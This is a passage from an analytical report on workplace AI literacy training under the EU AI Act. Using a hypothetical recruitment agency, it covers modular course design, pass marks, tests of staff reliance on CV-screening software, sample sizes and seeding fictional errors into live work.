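Nobody appears to have measured whether employees catch more wrong advice since Article 4 took effect. Companies have more incentive to keep training records than to measure results, because an attendance list is cheap and easy to show to an inspector. Scilife advises companies that "a training record you can produce beats a policy you can quote". Lewis Silkin expects companies to document training and awareness programmes without certifying anyone's competence.

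Attendance records are weak evidence that a caseworker would notice a wrong score. The physicians in Lahore had all completed a 20-hour course, and planted errors still misled them. A questionnaire at the end of a course would add little evidence, as the French workshop showed.

The duty may still do some good, because without it some employers would probably offer no training. Good records also let an investigator check, after an incident, whether anyone had taught the staff about the fault that caused it. An employer that follows the German advice to evaluate its training could also choose a demanding objective, such as having staff catch more seeded errors without rejecting more correct advice, and its records would then be evidence of competence.

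Article 26 gives regulators more to enforce. From December 2027, an authority could ask a recruitment agency for evidence that its overseers are competent, and refuse to accept a list of names. The amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could explain what evidence an employer should hold. The guidelines would also have to address employers' incentive to avoid testing their staff, since a test may show that staff miss half the errors, and that result could later count against the employer in court. If regulators want employers to run such tests, they should treat a poor result followed by better training as a sign of compliance.

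## How should a modular programme be put together and tested?

The law largely leaves employers to decide what their staff learn. A hypothetical recruitment agency has 60 employees and uses software to screen CVs. Forty employees, in accounts, marketing and IT, never open the software. Sixteen recruiters use it every day. Four team leaders also use it, choose its settings and can switch it off. If everyone takes the same course, either the accountants spend hours learning about software they never use, or the recruiters learn too little about it.

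A modular programme consists of short units, and each person takes only those that fit their role, the system they use and the harm a mistake could do. Separate units are also easier to keep up to date. When the vendor changes the software, the agency can rewrite the unit on that software's weaknesses without changing the one on chatbots. It can also test each unit separately and drop any that make no difference.

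### Tiers of people and stages of content

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a proposal from the think tank Interface, sorts people by how they work with AI and how serious the consequences are, rather than by job title, seniority or technical background. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, sorts the training content instead.

| | Interface: who needs it, and what they learn | Bundesnetzagentur: what the stage contains |
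|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | Everyone, including contractors: what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, common risks and where to report problems | Terms and history, types of AI, general opportunities and risks |
| **Middle** | People who need an AI system for their job: its limits and typical failures, how to check its output, when to pass a case on | The organisation's role as developer or user, technical aspects of its AI, specific risks and legal classification |
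| **Top** | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems: monitoring, malfunctions, bias, when and how to override | Role-specific training with a technical, legal or ethical focus |

Interface's tiers are cumulative, so an overseer also needs everything in the lower ones. Occasional chatbot users are in the basic tier, and people whose jobs depend on a chatbot are in the middle one. Interface puts recruitment screening in the top tier, so all 20 people at the agency who use the software belong there, including the 16 who have no say over its settings.

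The two schemes differ most in their top level of training. The regulator's role-specific stage could be a course on copyright for the marketing team, whereas Interface reserves its top tier for systems that the law classes as high-risk. Interface's rule is easy to apply, but a caseworker can also harm a family by following a wrong score from software that the law does not list as high-risk. It would be safer for the top tier to include anyone whose wrong decision could seriously harm someone.

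Interface also recommends a different record for each tier. For the basic tier, a record of awareness training is enough. For the middle tier, the employer adds a written explanation of how the training fits the role and its risks. Only the top tier requires a documented assessment of competence, which the employer reviews at least once a year or when the system changes.

Both schemes help an employer decide who needs what training, but neither sets exercises or pass marks. Neither comes with evidence that people trained this way make better decisions.

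### What employers have reported

The EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) describes programmes at 28 organisations as of April 2025. Several resemble the tiers. Generali, an Italian insurer, has basic courses for all employees, intermediate ones for people who use AI systems, and advanced ones for people who build or maintain them. Employees must pass an assessment before taking the higher levels.

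Gjensidige, a Norwegian insurer, requires everyone to take an online course and then trains people by role. Staff who handle claims learn about the systems they use and the risks of AI in claims work. Colleagues teach them about software that Gjensidige built. For software it bought, the company relies mainly on the supplier's materials, which are unlikely to show where the product fails on Gjensidige's claims.

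The closest match to the invented agency is TIM, an Italian telecommunications company, which ran an AI course for its human resources department on recruiting, managing talent and appraising performance. TIM interviewed representatives of each department about their needs, then checked the topics in focus groups. The plan, which also included courses for the sales and finance departments, came to 10,000 hours of training for 800 employees, or about 12.5 hours each.

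None of these companies reported whether employees made better decisions. Gjensidige tracked participation and completion, and said it was too early to measure impact. TIM reported hours and headcounts. Generali also measured satisfaction and gains in skills, and reported that about 40% of participants saw their role develop after training. Those role changes may matter to the participants, but they do not show whether anyone handles a wrong recommendation better.

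Anekanta AI, a small consultancy, came closer to measuring decisions. It reported that its training had more than halved the need to redo AI-assisted risk assessments by hand, and that experienced staff reviewed the results. But its entry gives no number of assessments and no comparison with untrained staff, so better software could equally explain the improvement. Workday, which makes personnel software, called knowledge tests a potentially unreliable measure of training and said it was looking for ways to connect training to measurable outcomes.

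None of the 28 entries describes a comparison group or a test of whether employees reject wrong advice. These employers were probably keener than most, because the EU AI Office surveyed only companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI. Some may have measured more since. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* announced a collection of more than 40 examples.

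### A programme for CV-screening software

Suppose the agency's software gives each CV a score from 0 to 100 and recommends whether to shortlist the applicant. Its developers trained it on clients' past decisions about whom to interview. Before writing any lessons, the agency runs the software on 300 closed applications. Three experienced recruiters judge the same CVs against the written job criteria without seeing the scores. The comparison shows that the software scores people too low after a career break and too high when their CV repeats phrases from the job advertisement.

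The agency then builds seven modules and a final test, in this order:

| Module | Who and how long | What the person can do afterwards | Pass mark | Why include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at work | Everyone, 45 minutes | Check a chatbot's claim against a source and report a problem to the right person | Judge 5 of 6 chatbot answers correctly | Trials, with mixed results |
| Ranking without software | Recruiters and leaders, 45 minutes | Rank ten CVs by the job criteria and defend the order | Pick 4 of the experts' top 5 | Comparable fields, mainly aviation |
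| Knowing the software | Recruiters and leaders, 1 hour | Predict which CVs the software will misjudge, and in which direction | 9 of 12 CVs | Trials, with mixed results |
| Reading the scores | Recruiters and leaders, 30 minutes | Work out how many recommendations are right and how many good applicants the software misses | Both numbers right on a new example | Trials of the arithmetic, not of decisions |
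| What the software leaves out | Recruiters and leaders, 1 hour | Give a relevant, checkable reason for overriding a score | Sort 8 of 10 reasons correctly | Mostly judgement |
| Practice cases | Recruiters and leaders, two sessions of 90 minutes | Accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones | None, because this is practice | Comparable fields, mainly control-room simulators |
| Final test | Recruiters and leaders, 90 minutes | The same, on new CVs and without feedback | Reject 8 of 12 wrong recommendations and accept 20 of 24 right ones | Judgement |
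| Watching the software | Team leaders, 2 hours | Find a fault in the records, suspend the software and trace the applicants it affected | Complete all three steps in a drill | Judgement |

An accountant spends 45 minutes on the training, a recruiter eight and a half hours and a team leader ten and a half. The agency's 60 people spend 208 hours in total, compared with 630 if everyone took every module.

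Recruiters first rank CVs without the software, because they need to be able to judge a CV before they can judge the software's recommendations. Anyone who fails this step needs training in recruitment before any more training in AI.

In the module on knowing the software, six of the 12 CVs fall into the software's two weak spots. The other six look similar, but the software scores them correctly. One of these is from an applicant who took a year off twenty years ago. Without such cases, recruiters may learn to distrust the score of everyone with a career gap, much as people in the exam-question study applied warnings to questions that the warnings did not fit.

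The exercise on scores uses counts of people. A vacancy attracts 400 applicants, 40 of them suitable. The software recommends 60, of whom 30 are suitable. Recruiters work out that half the recommendations are wrong and that 10 suitable applicants are among the 340 the software did not recommend. The software is right about 360 of the 400 applicants, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but a recruiter who reads only the recommended CVs will miss a quarter of the suitable applicants.

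In the module on what the software leaves out, recruiters compare 30 past recommendations and count who was recommended and who was not, by sex, age and career history. They then sort ten reasons for overriding a low score into those that are relevant and checkable, such as "She ran the same kind of warehouse for six years under a different job title", and those that are not, such as "He seems like a good fit". No trial has shown that these exercises make hiring fairer, but they remind recruiters that the software predicts whom clients would have interviewed in the past, not who would do the job well.

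The practice sessions are a week apart and contain 12 CVs each, with feedback after every decision. A third of the recommendations are wrong. Some promote weak applicants and others reject strong ones, because practice with one kind of error may not help with the other. The trainer explains that errors are far more common in the exercise than at work.

Refreshers begin two months later. Every other month, recruiters review six new CVs in about 20 minutes. They also take a refresher whenever a new version of the software is introduced. They see some of the CVs without a score, so that they keep practising their own judgement.

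Nobody has tested this whole sequence, and modules that help separately may not help more when combined. If the agency could spare only half a day, it should keep the practice cases and the module on knowing the software. These come closest to the decisions recruiters make at work, and both have at least some experimental support.

### What a pass mark can tell the agency

The final test has two pass marks so that nobody can pass by rejecting every recommendation.

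Twelve errors are still too few to measure one person well. If someone catches six of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12) ≈ 0.28

or about 28 percentage points either way. The recruiter's usual rate could plausibly be anywhere between 22% and 78%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 96 errors, which would stretch the 90-minute test to about 12 hours.

With a pass mark of eight, about 19% of recruiters who usually catch half the errors would pass, and about 28% of those who usually catch 70% would fail. No research supports eight over seven or nine, so a fail should lead to more practice and a second set of CVs. Using the result in a pay review would be unfair.

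### Why questionnaires and completion records are not enough

The agency wants to find out what recruiters do when the software is wrong. Completion records show only that they finished a course, and questionnaires measure what they know or, more often, what they think they know.

Researchers have developed many questionnaires to measure AI literacy, but few suit workplace training. According to Interface, a 2024 review by Lintner found that the validated ones were made for students and the general population. Researchers had rarely tested them beyond basic validity and had tested none across cultures. Interface therefore recommends developing a sound workplace measure before introducing a certificate, because an early certificate could encourage employers to buy untested courses.

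A study at Carnegie Mellon University illustrates how a general test can miss what people learn. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of training for robotics work in the US Navy, with 13 trainees each. The trainees took six units on using AI, with a short quiz before and after each. In both rounds, they scored significantly higher on the quizzes after the units than on those before (p = 0.0002 in the second round), but their scores on a general AI-literacy test did not improve significantly (p = 0.165 and p = 0.28).

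The general test in the first round included questions such as which research field is also a subfield of AI. Some answers were out of date, such as that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems and that AI struggles with irony. The researchers replaced much of the test for the second round, but the new version did not detect the improvement either.

Multiple-choice questions about realistic problems were more successful. One described a model that predicts landing-gear failures, and maintenance reports that say only "mechanical issue". Trainees had to recognise that vague reports would make it hard for the model to learn useful patterns. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.70 with how well people explained their choices in a practical exercise (compared with 0.24 for the general test), and at 0.61 with how well they trained a model to recognise objects (compared with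 0.43). The general test correlated slightly more strongly with performance on another task, collecting and organising photographs (0.51 compared with 0.39).

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The correlations come from ten people, so the true value behind a correlation of 0.61 could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The quizzes used the same questions before and after each unit, so part of the gain may come from trainees remembering them. The paper gives two different figures, 3 and 12, for the number of first-round trainees who took the general test afterwards. Bogart and colleagues gave the realistic questions only after training, so they could not check whether those scores rise when people learn.

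The programme also left out its unit on decision support, which was less relevant to robotics, so the study provides no evidence that a scenario test predicts how people respond to wrong advice. It does support the more modest idea that employers should test people on tasks close to their own work. A recruiter, for example, would assess CVs with a recommendation on the screen.

### A test that measures reliance

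Such a test needs CVs with a defensible answer. The three experienced recruiters judge each CV separately, and the agency uses only those on which they agree in the test. Borderline CVs are still useful for discussion, but nobody should lose marks for disagreeing with one expert.

For each CV, the recruiter decides once without the software's recommendation and once with it. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had participants decide each case twice in this way.

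Suppose one recruiter has these results:

| | Right recommendation (24 CVs) | Wrong recommendation (12 CVs) |
|---|---|---|
| First decision agreed with the software | 16 | 5 |
| First decision differed, then switched to the software's answer | 6 | 3 |
| First decision differed and stayed the same | 2 | 4 |

If the recruiter never changed a first decision that already agreed with the software, they ended up accepting 8 of the 12 wrong recommendations (67%) and rejecting 2 of the 24 right ones (8%). These two rates are the main results, and the agency should always report them together.

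Five of the eight errors were already in the recruiter's first decisions, before the software gave any advice, so this recruiter needs help with reading CVs as well as with resisting recommendations. Ten of the 22 experiments used two measures that cover only the cases where the first decision differed from the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that the person corrected after right advice, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that the person kept despite wrong advice, here 4 of 7, or 57%.

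Deciding before seeing the system's score may itself make people more careful, or more stubborn. If recruiters at work see the score as soon as they open a CV, some test cases should also show it immediately. The agency can grade only the final decision in those cases.

Testing the programme also requires a comparison group, and the fairest way to form one is to draw lots for who trains first. Everyone takes the test a week after the first group's training and again three months later with new CVs. The second group then takes the course. This way everyone gets the training, and the agency learns whether it worked and whether the effect lasted. Half of each group should start with one set of CVs and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets is not mistaken for progress or forgetting.

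This is simplest before the software goes live. If recruiters are already using it, the second group cannot reasonably spend three months deciding about real applicants without help, particularly where the law requires competent overseers. A trained colleague could review their decisions in the meantime. Colleagues who share an office may also tell each other about the training, which would make its effect look smaller. Randomly assigning whole offices, rather than individuals, avoids this but requires more people.

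An agency should run the test on its own staff instead of relying on published results. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online workers, and many of the tasks had little to do with what the participants knew.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose untrained recruiters accept 50% of wrong recommendations and the agency hopes that training cuts this to 30%. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is

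n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the agency would need about 90 judgements per group. To detect a smaller improvement, from 50% to 40%, it would need about 384 per group.

It is tempting to divide 90 by 12 and conclude that eight people per group are enough. But the formula assumes that the judgements are independent, and 12 judgements from one person are not. A trusting recruiter will accept most of the wrong recommendations and a sceptical one will reject most of them, so each further answer from the same person adds less information. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of judgements by

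1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 for no more alike than those of different people to 1 for identical.

| ρ | Wrong-advice judgements per group | People per group, with 12 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 140 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 24 |
| 0.4 | 487 | 41 |

The agency can estimate ρ from a pilot. Longer tests only slightly reduce the number of people needed. If ρ is 0.2 and each person judges 24 wrong recommendations instead of 12, the agency still needs about 21 people per group.

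With ten people in each group, the agency could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 50% to about 20%. It could pool results with other agencies that use the same software, or ask the vendor to organise a joint test. A small test is still useful for looking at individual cases. If 17 of 20 recruiters accept the same wrong recommendation, the agency has found something to teach, regardless of whether the test shows that the course works.

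Harm from too much suspicion is even harder to detect. If training raised the share of correct recommendations that people reject from 10% to 15%, the agency would need about 680 independent judgements per group to have the same chance of detecting the change. This is one reason the test should contain more correct recommendations than incorrect ones.

Even such a small rise can matter if correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones at work. The agency should therefore apply both rates to the mix of correct and wrong recommendations its recruiters see on the job before it calls the training a success.

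### Seeding errors in live work

People taking a test know they are being tested, and they have time and no phone calls to answer. To find out what recruiters do on a busy afternoon, the agency could insert wrong recommendations into their daily work.

The agency should never plant a training error in a real applicant's score, because someone may lose a job if the recruiter misses it. It is safer to invent an applicant. The agency can add a fictional CV that meets every criterion and give it a low score, or add one that clearly fails and give it a high score. This is much harder in a hospital, where a false alert about an invented patient could still draw a nurse away from a real one.

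A fictional applicant might also take a real person's place on a shortlist, or a recruiter might waste an hour trying to phone them. The software should therefore identify each fictional CV as fictional as soon as the recruiter has decided on it, and reopen the shortlist if the CV took a place. A team leader needs a list of all the fictional CVs and a way to withdraw them immediately. The agency also has to keep them out of its hiring statistics and any data the vendor uses to train the next version of the software.

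If each recruiter and team leader sees one seeded error a week, the agency collects 260 judgements in 13 weeks. If half of the errors are caught, the margin of error for the whole team would be about 6 percentage points if the judgements were independent, and about 11 if each person's judgements were correlated at ρ = 0.2. For any one person, it would be about 27 points. Live seeding can therefore show how well the team catches errors and whether that changes after training or an update, but it is a poor basis for ranking recruiters.

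Before testing starts, the agency should tell staff that fictional CVs will appear, roughly how often, who will see the results and what those results will not affect. Staff don't need to know which CVs are fictional or on which days they will appear. If recruiters discover a secret test, they may reasonably conclude that their employer is trying to catch them out, and stop reporting their own mistakes.

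An announcement will probably make people more careful, which will improve the results. That would distort a one-off study, but if the seeding is permanent, the added care is part of the benefit.

Telling staff about the tests could make a recruiter more likely to assume that a bizarre score is only a test, reject it and move on. If the score was real, nobody learns that the software has a fault. Staff should report every suspicious recommendation in the same way, and the agency should thank them whether the applicant was real or not.
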